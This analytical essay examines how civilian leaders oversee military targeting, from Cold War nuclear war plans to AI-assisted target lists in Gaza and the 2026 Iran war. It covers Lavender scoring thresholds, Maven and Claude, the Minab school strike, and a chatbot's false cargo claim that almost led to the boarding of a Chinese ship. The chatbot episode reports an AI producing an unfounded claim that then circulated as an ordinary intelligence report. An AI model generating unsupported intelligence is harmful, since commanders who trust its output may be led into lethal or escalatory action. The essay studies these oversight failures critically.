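Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, inspected the plan in Omaha in November 1960. Power cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from the president giving him nearly the authority of the defense secretary. He and two assistants found that the damage rules produced "overkill" and inflated the number of weapons the services appeared to need. Kistiakowsky still recommended putting the plan into effect, as the best anyone could expect in the circumstances.

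Eisenhower later told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but his own decisions had contributed to it. In February 1960 he accepted the mix of military and urban targets that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended, despite his worries about overkill, and in August he insisted that the first strike be simultaneous. By the time he saw what these decisions meant in weapons and targets, he had two months left in office.

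McNamara visited Omaha two weeks after President John Kennedy's inauguration and questioned the damage rules and the likely fallout. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, went further and proposed a different attack. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memo summarizing his proposal, describes a small surprise strike on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. A civilian with access to the data could therefore devise an option that the planners in Omaha had not offered, although a surprise first strike was not a cautious option.

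The Joint Chiefs agreed to add options to the next plan, but one insider later called them "five choices for massive retaliation". *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives the numbers for 1971.

| Attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and top command centers | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | The same, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
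| Preemptive | All of these, plus nuclear forces and industry in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | All of these, including cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and conventional forces outside cities, and top command centers | 3,200 | 2,100 |

A president could also exclude Moscow, Beijing or whole countries. But all five options started from at least 3,200 weapons, which made them useless for a small crisis, such as one over a single border town.

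### Nixon's request for smaller options

President Richard Nixon received a briefing on the plan a week after taking office in January 1969. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, soon began asking for options for smaller attacks that a president might credibly threaten. The Joint Chiefs reported back that the plan was fine and that changes would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the memo that came with their report.

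In March 1970 Kissinger went to Omaha for a briefing. SAC's commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported afterward that it had gone well and that "certain aspects of the SIOP" had been "deliberately not gone into". In agency theory, this is an agent limiting what the principal can detect. Kissinger noticed that the supposedly limited options involved an enormous number of missiles, but he did not have the planning rules, so he could not tell SAC what to change.

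In early 1972, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird set up a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief. It proposed several sizes of attack, including some small enough to signal restraint. Nixon signed a directive based on this work in January 1974, and the Pentagon issued detailed guidance that April. A new plan took effect in early 1976, seven years after the first briefing and after Nixon had resigned.

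The White House shared responsibility for the delay with the planners in Omaha. Nixon showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger raised the subject in 1970, and in 1973 SAC's commander told a visiting official that designing limited options would require a presidential directive, which did not yet exist. White House officials also had trouble explaining what they wanted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* describes a 1974 memo recording Kissinger's complaint that many of the new options were "too timid". He later said he had lost faith in the idea, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*.

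The 1974 guidance had the same weakness. It set numerical goals for large attacks, such as moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the economic base that supported the enemy's war effort. It described limited attacks only in general terms, so the planners had to decide for themselves what "limited" meant.

Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan issued new guidance in 1980 and 1981, again asking for limited attacks and ways to spare cities. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, concludes that the planners in Omaha followed this guidance loosely at best. The options that supposedly spared cities would have destroyed them, and every attack in the plan was large. No civilian office was responsible for comparing the finished plan with the president's instructions, so each administration could believe that it had solved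 the problem.

### The case for one large plan

The planners had serious reasons for preferring a single large attack. Gerry Miller, a naval officer during the dispute over Polaris, says in WGBH's *Rivalry Between Military Branches over Nuclear Targeting* that targeting was "highly questionable" before the joint staff existed. Bombers also depended on earlier strikes to clear their routes, so removing one group of targets could endanger crews flying to another. The planners in Omaha argued that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving out any category of target would make it less effective.

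The second reason was survivability. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs until 1960, wanted strikes that forces could carry out automatically, because communications might fail once the war began. His successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, added that a Soviet attack could destroy any weapons the United States held back. Lemnitzer also thought restraint would work only if the Soviets showed it too, which he considered unrealistic. Energy Skeptic's blog post *The Nuclear Bomb is Back!* reproduces passages from Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb* (2020) that include Lemnitzer's reply to the Kennedy administration.

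A Pentagon study done for Kissinger later supported part of this argument. It found that American command centers could carry out a prepared attack but were not survivable and capable enough to run a limited nuclear war. Some civilians also doubted that the Soviets would show restraint. In 1973 State Department planners warned Kissinger not to be overconfident about controlling escalation.

These arguments justify coordination and preparing a large attack in advance, and they give officers good grounds to advise a president against a small one. They do not justify labeling a large attack "limited" or hiding parts of the plan from the president's adviser. If small attacks were unworkable, the president needed to know that before a crisis.

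### Systems Analysis and the defense budget

McNamara had more control over how many weapons the services bought than over where they aimed them. His Office of Systems Analysis, led by the economist Alain Enthoven, employed civilians to compare the costs and effects of different forces. Because these analysts made their own calculations, McNamara could question a service's request without waiting for that service to supply an alternative.

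Analysis helped limit the number of land-based missiles, but military resistance limited its influence. According to Kaplan, the Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles and McNamara held the number to 1,000. Kaysen argued that the country needed even fewer. McNamara accepted his reasoning but said he could not go lower without a rebellion by the Joint Chiefs.

An officer could also produce useful analysis if a civilian asked the question. In 1964 Kent, working for the Pentagon's research chief, studied whether the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack by buying shelters, missile defenses and more weapons aimed at Soviet forces. He found that for every three dollars the United States spent, the Soviets could cancel the benefit by spending one dollar on more missiles. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, accused him of selling out the service, but McNamara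 sent the study to the White House.

Civilians did not gain similar control over the calculations in Omaha during these years. In 1970, Laird assigned the Joint Chiefs to do a detailed quantitative analysis of the war plan and had the assistant secretary for systems analysis help them. This put the officers responsible for the plan in charge of evaluating it.

### Franklin Miller's review

In the early 1980s, Franklin Miller, the Pentagon's director of strategic policy, began to notice gaps between presidential guidance and the war plan. By 1986 his small group of analysts had obtained targeting data that civilians had not seen before. They found that the plan had no truly limited options and no real way to spare cities. With the support of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, they wrote guidance for both.

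A much deeper review began in 1989 under the next defense secretary, Dick Cheney. By Kaplan's account, Cheney gave Miller's team a mandate to examine the plan target by target, and an officer on loan from Omaha handed Miller the "Blue Book", a thick manual of the plan's formulas and assumptions. It explained how the planners had produced the attack options in the thin book that presidents had.

A war plan could appear to follow orders without doing so. The option to avoid cities excluded only 24 "urban areas" from attack. Planners drew each area's boundary around the places where 95 percent of the city's people lived, so weapons could still hit factories and government buildings outside it. The smallest "limited" attack used nearly 1,000 missiles. An intelligence analyst told Miller that Soviet radar could distinguish only about 200 missiles before they blurred together, so the Soviets could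 not have told this attack from an all-out one.

Other rules wasted weapons. The planners targeted every Soviet railway bridge above a certain length and every rail yard above a certain capacity, whether or not the army used it, so they had assigned 725 weapons to the transport network. They did not target road bridges. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* describes a factory, a rail yard and the defense ministry in Moscow that one weapon could have destroyed. Because different people handled each target, the planners had assigned several weapons to each. Miller's aide Gil Klinger counted 689 weapons aimed within fifty miles of Moscow.

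Klinger eventually learned why nobody in Omaha had asked how many weapons were enough. The services had barred the joint staff from setting requirements when it was created, because Navy admirals feared that the Air Force would use it to control their budget. The planners therefore assigned every weapon they received. In 1990 SAC's commander, General Jack Chain, told Congress that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets (Tannenwald 2020, *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*). But the planners had also looked for more targets because the arsenal had grown.

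According to Kaplan, the review cut the number of strategic weapons the plan required from about 12,000 to 5,888, and later changes reduced it to 3,500. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, published as the review ended in 1991, reported that the Pentagon was removing between 1,000 and more than 2,000 of about 8,500 targets, roughly half of them in Eastern Europe.

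Better oversight explains only part of these cuts. The Warsaw Pact was collapsing, budgets were shrinking, and American negotiators expected a treaty to reduce the arsenal to about 9,000 weapons. The newspaper's sources also said that military leaders had asked for the review. General Lee Butler had pushed for reform on the Joint Staff before he took over SAC in 1991. Much of the account of how civilians succeeded comes from Miller himself, whose recollections appear in Butler's memoir. But the mismatches he describes are specific, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed the cuts.

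### Access, staff and political backing

Kistiakowsky had access and a letter from the president, but only two assistants and little time. Kissinger had influence in the White House and several years to work, but the planners in Omaha kept their assumptions from him. McNamara had a skilled civilian staff but assigned it mainly to the budget. Miller's team had the formulas, people who could interpret them, and a defense secretary who kept supporting the work when officers resisted. Those officers did not know the whole plan either, and Kaplan writes that colonels and generals on the Joint Staff were stunned by what the civilians found.

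The final review took about two years, but Miller had spent most of the previous decade getting to where he could start it. In the three decades since Kistiakowsky's visit, presidents had kept rewriting their guidance, but the mismatch lay in definitions and formulas they never saw.

Miller's team could not correct a bad estimate even with full access. SAC had aimed 69 warheads at one anti-missile site near Moscow, because the guidance required near-certain destruction and SAC's intelligence staff believed that the site's interceptors were very effective. Miller's team thought the number was absurd, but they used the same estimate in their own calculation and left all 69 in place. After the Cold War, Western inspectors found that the site could not have shot down a single warhead.

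## Ranked target lists in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States in Iran from February 2026, used software to help build target lists that their forces attacked within days or hours. The planners in Omaha had taken months to draw up a list that nobody wanted to use. In both recent wars the software did target nomination, which means proposing a person, building or object for possible attack before anyone approves a strike. Both militaries insist that people made the decisions. Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from officers and officials who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of it.

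### Gospel and Lavender

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli officers worked through a "target bank", a database of hundreds of militants and places that analysts had vetted in advance. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed up to 1,200 people in Israel, the air force used up much of the bank within days. Intelligence officers then came under intense pressure to find more targets, according to the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Five officers said many intelligence officers had a daily goal for how many targets to find.

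Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes striking buildings and other structures that the military believes militants are using. It cross-references phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals. The Conversation put Gospel's capacity at 100 bombing targets a day.

Lavender proposes people as targets. The fullest description is in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Developers trained the program on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which features they shared, then searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes features that such a machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender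 gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, and officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people on Lavender's list by hand and found that 90 percent of those people had some affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. The list held about 37,000 people at its longest. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered his family's home.

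If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no affiliation with Hamas. The number may have been higher, because the staff had tested the program on one sample and officers later moved the threshold. B. said that they attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets, and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defense workers. Another source said that the training data had already included civil defense workers.

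An average error rate is a poor measure of the effect of lowering a threshold. Suppose a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly, and a lower one adds 17,000 people, 2,700 of them wrongly. The error rate is 10 percent for the whole list but 16 percent for the people added. A minister who heard only the 10 percent figure would underestimate the risk of lowering the threshold.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that it had no such kill list, that the programs only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It told Kingsley that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

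Kingsley's interviews help explain the contradiction. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military may therefore have described its written procedure accurately, even though some units ignored it. A minister who had read the procedure would not have known how those units worked.

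### Limits on civilian deaths

At 1 p.m. on October 7, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Israeli rules had four limits on civilian deaths (zero, five, ten and twenty), and the order made the highest one standard. In previous wars with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. A senior officer said the military could no longer reserve approval for senior commanders because it had to carry out thousands of strikes in a short time, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*.

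B. recalled that the limit for junior militants dropped from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult when whole families were at home, and then rose again. For comparison, +972 Magazine cites General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led war against the Islamic State. Gersten said that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

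On October 8 the Israeli leadership ruled that strikes in Gaza could together endanger up to 500 civilians a day, which allowed 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. It removed the daily limit two days later. The remaining limit on each strike hardly restricted the campaign as a whole. At 20 civilians for each of 37,000 targets, strikes could endanger 740,000 people, nearly a third of Gaza's population. Nobody proposed killing that many, but the target list and the limit per strike would not have prevented it.

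The civilian count that officers compared with the limit was an estimate. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to judge what share of each sector's residents had left. Officers typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 40 people had lived in a building and phone activity in the sector had dropped by 80 percent, the estimate would be eight civilians, well under the limit of 20. But if half of the silent phones had only lost power or signal, 24 people would still be there and the strike would exceed the limit.

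Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that such tools could lead commanders to wrongly conclude that an area held few or no civilians. Senior American special operations officers repeatedly raised similar concerns with their Israeli counterparts from November 2023, according to Kingsley. The Israeli military did not address questions about the model but said its methods followed the law.

Political leaders' clearest reported role was in approving some of the strikes that endangered the most civilians. Four officers told Kingsley that strikes endangering more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or, sometimes, the political leadership. Kingsley attributes the 20-civilian limit to the military leadership, and +972 Magazine attributes the decision to rely on Lavender to the army. Some decisions were made at much lower levels. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to a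 tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu promised on October 7 to turn the places where Hamas operated "into rubble". His speech set no numerical limits on civilian deaths. Ministers may have learned of the army's limits or approved them in private, so the public record does not show that the army hid the limits from them. It does show that the 20-civilian limit filtered the options senior officials had to consider, because mid-ranking officers could generally approve a strike they expected to kill 19 civilians without referring it to anyone above them.

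### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States attacked more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on February 28, 2026. By mid-April the total had passed 13,000, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Palantir's Maven Smart System.

Maven combines more than 150 inputs, including satellite images, radar and reports from human sources, and displays them in one program. Image-recognition models then help staff find objects in the images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that staff mostly use the AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas analysts have usually identified fixed sites long before a war.

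The program can then suggest targets and help staff rank them. Next, it helps pair each target with a weapon, based on details such as the fuel and munitions required. Planners use the results to build strike packages, the sets of forces and weapons for an attack. Lawyers, commanders and launch crews come later in the process. Before the Iran campaign, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to Bloomberg's investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

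Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times account deserves more weight because the report is based on interviews with officials. But the accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer adds it to the list. Anthropic was by then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models.

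Admiral Cooper said that Central Command's forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets, according to Particle News. He also said that humans make the final decisions.

### Review time per target

According to an article in War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This calculation assumes that reviewers take one target at a time and do all the work on the day of the attack, and the result is very different under other assumptions.

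| Case | Assumptions | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, Lavender | B.'s own account of his check | 20 seconds |
| Iran, senior official | One person reads 1,000 entries in a 12-hour day | 43 seconds |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 targets in a single queue for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Iran, to mid-April | 13,000 targets in a single queue for 44 days | 4.9 minutes |
| Iran, review in advance | 1,000 targets, ten teams working around the clock for 48 hours | 29 minutes |

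The ten teams are hypothetical, but the 48 hours reflect Albergotti's report that reviewers normally look over fixed targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Pentagon has compiled its list of such targets over decades, so the people who approved an attack in February 2026 were relying on earlier work. The 86 seconds therefore probably understates the total effort behind each target. It better describes the position of a senior official who tried to judge the whole list personally.

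The short checks in Gaza were partly a choice. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Working 12 hours a day, 300 officers could have spent an hour on each name and finished in a little over ten days. Israel had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets, although they also had other work and the war was moving quickly. One officer defended the short checks to +972 Magazine, saying that junior militants were not worth the staff time and that he accepted the resulting errors.

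### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28 two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. Most of the dead were children. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the toll at over 170. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* reports that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, cited at least 156 deaths, including 26 teachers and seven parents who were trying to get their children out.

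In July, Cohen noted in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. But in November, Iran's Press TV gave 168 deaths in total, including 123 children, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). The repeated 168 suggests that early reports mistook the total for the number of children.

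The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis that found a dividing wall had appeared between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings, and the school had its own website. But American targeting data still listed the building as a military site, and Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) information, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

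Albergotti's sources concluded that people were at fault, and officials told The New York Times much the same. On this view, analysts had put the site on a list years earlier and failed to notice that it had changed, so new technology had little to do with the error. Later reporting supports the first part of the argument. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

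The later reporting also found mistakes in 2026 that involved software. Maven received the site with its old label, along with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Officials from the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

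CNN's sources described a different failure. Critical databases did contain warnings to commanders that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", Cohen writes. If both accounts are right, commanders dismissed warnings at one stage while other staff relied on software to warn them. Each group could then assume that the entry had passed a check.

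The Pentagon has not disclosed how Maven ranked the school, whether anyone used Claude on the site's file, or whether the bypassed warnings were visible in Maven. More than 120 House Democrats asked on March 12 whether AI had identified the school as a target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cautions that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. The evidence therefore supports the claim that staff relied too much on software, but not that a model chose the school.

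### The case for the tools

The Minab strike is also an argument for using more AI. Computer vision is good at comparing new satellite images with old ones, and Albergotti points out that even an internet search could have found the school. Reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have sent the site for an image comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

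Using software may also make targeting decisions less vengeful. B., who had lost people on October 7, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is reasonable for individual judgments, but the same officers worked under limits that commanders had loosened in the days after the attack, and software will apply a vengeful policy consistently.

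Greater precision also may not reduce mistakes if the number of strikes grows. A force that hits 100 targets with an error rate of 2 percent makes two mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes, the force makes ten. Albergotti, who compares military AI to self-driving cars, concedes that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could improve targeting but finds that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy.

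The War on the Rocks article proposes using some of the time AI saves for oversight. A second AI system would challenge each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds during planning. It could also remind commanders of precedents or an ally's concerns. The article acknowledges that examining a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saves. Someone would also have to decide which objections were serious enough to stop a strike.

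### Approval and political control

Approving each strike gives a leader real control when the question is political and the strikes are few. War on the Rocks describes a commander who is a lawful target but is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. Under British targeting doctrine, a lawyer considers whether a strike would be legal, and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen at all. A minister who knows about the talks can answer the policy question, but she could not do so through the settings of a targeting program.

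Requiring the defense secretary's personal approval would have done little to protect the school in Minab, because the secretary would have read an entry for a Revolutionary Guard facility and probably approved it. Asking when anyone had last checked the site would have been more useful, and a leader could have asked that about the whole list at once. At 86 seconds per entry, an official could read about 42 of 1,000 entries in an hour. In the same hour, the official could ask how many entries nobody had checked for more than a year and order staff to remove them until someone had.

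The age of the data matters more as the list grows. Suppose that one entry in 1,000 is out of date and its target is now a civilian site, that the errors are independent, and that no later check catches them. A day of 1,000 strikes then has a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one such site (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). In 13,000 strikes, the expected number of such sites hit is 13. A leader who approves the pace of the campaign and accepts the state of the database has accepted this risk, whether or not anyone approves each strike separately.

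In the American case, civilian officials did make some of the important decisions. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalize targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, cutting their staff by about 90 percent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. The teams also developed lower-risk ways to carry out strikes, so the cuts removed a source of options. Lawmakers warned that the cuts might have broken the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*).

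Nobody has shown that political leaders knew how a faster pace, fewer reviewers and an old database would work together. Still, civilian leaders controlled the pace and safeguards of the strikes in Iran, whereas the available accounts attribute most of the settings in Gaza to the military. The civilian leaders used that control to quicken the pace and weaken the safeguards. The assurance that a human approved every strike draws attention to the officer at the end of the process and away from those earlier decisions. An Israeli colonel came close to acknowledging this in a 2023 lecture on a similar system. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, before adding that people make the decisions.

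### The unreleased investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. The first two stages of the standard damage assessment, finished within a week, also pointed to American responsibility. The third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources linked the delay to a third-stage DIA assessment a year earlier that contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. The agency's director later lost his job. A US official, however, told Cohen that the separate investigation launched in March was meant to replace the third stage.

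If CNN's sources are right, political leaders had made their own monitoring worse. In Feaver's model, punishment makes agents behave as the principal wants. Here the leaders punished an agency that had reported unwelcome facts, which gave others a reason not to look for such facts.

An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and the command has held them since. The US official who spoke to Cohen said the delay was for further study, because the failures went back years. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). By October, the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, sources told Bloomberg, according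 to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In November, Iran said it had begun legal action in the United States and four European countries.

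Members of Congress have had trouble observing the war firsthand. A March 3 memo required Hegseth's personal approval for support of congressional visits to Central Command's region, and the Pentagon turned down requests from both parties, according to a summary of The Atlantic's reporting in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). According to the same summary, dated November 22, the Pentagon had still given no cause for the Minab strike. Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that month, blaming the dismantling of safeguards for the deaths.

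The House version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the Minab report within 30 days of its completion, so the Pentagon has no deadline while it still describes the investigation as ongoing. The Senate draft also calls for the report's release. Congress had not agreed on a final bill as of mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

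## The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

At Minab, American forces hit a building that had been mislabeled in their databases for years. In spring 2026, during the same war, they prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false claim that a chatbot had just generated. CNN first reported the incident on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The claim had circulated across the US military in an intelligence report. According to the report, the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Readers of the report had little reason to suspect that AI was involved.

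### From the manifest to the boarding party

The episode began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's story, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

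Military officials treated the report as regular intelligence. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, learned that a chatbot had helped produce it, and stopped the operation. The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

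The false report presented commanders with a problem that did not exist, but it removed none of their options, unlike a filter that drops a blockade from a list. They might have considered boarding the ship, following it or asking Beijing for an explanation, but each would have been a response to cargo that was not there. In such a case, a leader could see every option and still have no good one except questioning the report.

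### What each step removed

The intelligence from Hawaii had a known origin, but the chatbot's answer mixed it with other material. A reader could no longer easily tell which parts came from the manifest, which came from intercepts or open sources, and which the model had added. The analyst was best placed to notice the error, because comparing the answer with the original cargo description might have exposed it.

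Accounts differ on a detail that affects how easy that comparison was. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the intercepts to the chatbot and so could have read them first. In most other accounts, the chatbot drew on the intercepts itself, so the analyst may never have seen the records behind the conclusion. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* quotes CNN's wording, which fits the second version better.

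Combining sources can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a manifest lists an industrial part with many uses, a website mentions that such parts have nuclear uses, and somebody asks for fast delivery in an intercepted call. None of this points to a weapons program, but a summary that joins all three in one sentence can read as if three sources agree that there is one.

The second use of AI hid the fact that a machine had done part of the work, and probably hid much of the doubt as well. In a chat window, the user can at least see that a program wrote the answer. An analyst who writes up a finding by hand also has to decide what to name as the source and how confident to sound, and may realize then that there is no good answer. Software that drafts the report removes that chance to reconsider, much as Denzel found that planners who drafted quickly did not have to face the hard issues.

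A supervisor or a second analyst could still have asked for the underlying intelligence before the report went out. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed it. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

After that, few readers could have caught the mistake. Staff in Hawaii, if they received the report, might have noticed that it claimed more than their own intelligence supported. A specialist in nuclear trade might have questioned the identification. Most other readers had only the finished report, and the boarding party may have had only its orders. The party could have discovered the error by opening the cargo, but only after boarding a Chinese ship with weapons.

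### Why readers trusted the format

Commanders cannot redo every analyst's work, so they rely on signs that somebody has done it properly. According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report as reliable. That habit made sense when writing a report took a trained person, who had usually handled the sources and checked the facts, though the format never proved this. With a chatbot, an analyst can produce the same document without checking the facts.

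An invented example shows why readers may be slow to notice the change. Suppose that 90 percent of properly checked reports are right, that only 60 percent of reports based on unchecked chatbot answers are right, and that a commander wants at least 80 percent confidence before risking a boarding. A commander who knew that a report was based on an unchecked chatbot answer would wait. But if 5 percent of reports are of this kind and look like the rest, 88.5 percent of all reports are still right (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6), so the commander goes ahead, which is a sensible policy on average.

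If more than a third of the reports are unchecked, average reliability falls below 80 percent. The commander should then stop acting on any report in that format, including the sound ones, because readers cannot tell which reports were checked. Analysts who check their work are therefore also harmed when other analysts skip the check.

The analyst may have shown automation bias in the usual sense, which experimenters study by giving people advice they know comes from a machine. The commanders' mistake was different, because they thought they were trusting an analyst. A warning to be skeptical of AI would have helped them little unless somebody had also told them that AI was involved.

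A false report can also be used as evidence in later reports. If another analyst had found this report in a database, or another chatbot had retrieved it, the claim about the cargo would have seemed to have a second source.

### The late check and the missing standards

Officials found the error by checking how the analyst had produced the report. What prompted them to check is unknown. They may have found it late because each recipient could assume that somebody earlier had verified the claim, as different groups of staff apparently did with the Minab target. With an armed boarding of a Chinese ship imminent, someone had a strong reason to make sure.

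The check also depended on time. A boarding takes preparation, and commanders can call it off until the last minutes. An officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each target could not have re-examined the intelligence behind a name, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Checking just before the action is therefore much weaker protection in a fast bombing campaign than it was here.

The Maritime Executive judges that the episode was merely a misuse of resources because officials caught the error in time. That is a fair description of the outcome, but there is no sign that the officials were following a rule that would also catch the next error. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that there is no single set of standards for verifying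 what the tools produce. One source familiar with military policy complained of "no real guidance" on how human involvement in AI-assisted targeting is supposed to protect civilians and friendly troops. In the ship incident, people were involved throughout, from the analyst who asked the question and sent out the report to the commanders who prepared the operation.

The same officials described pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. Both claims are plausible but based on impressions rather than measurements.

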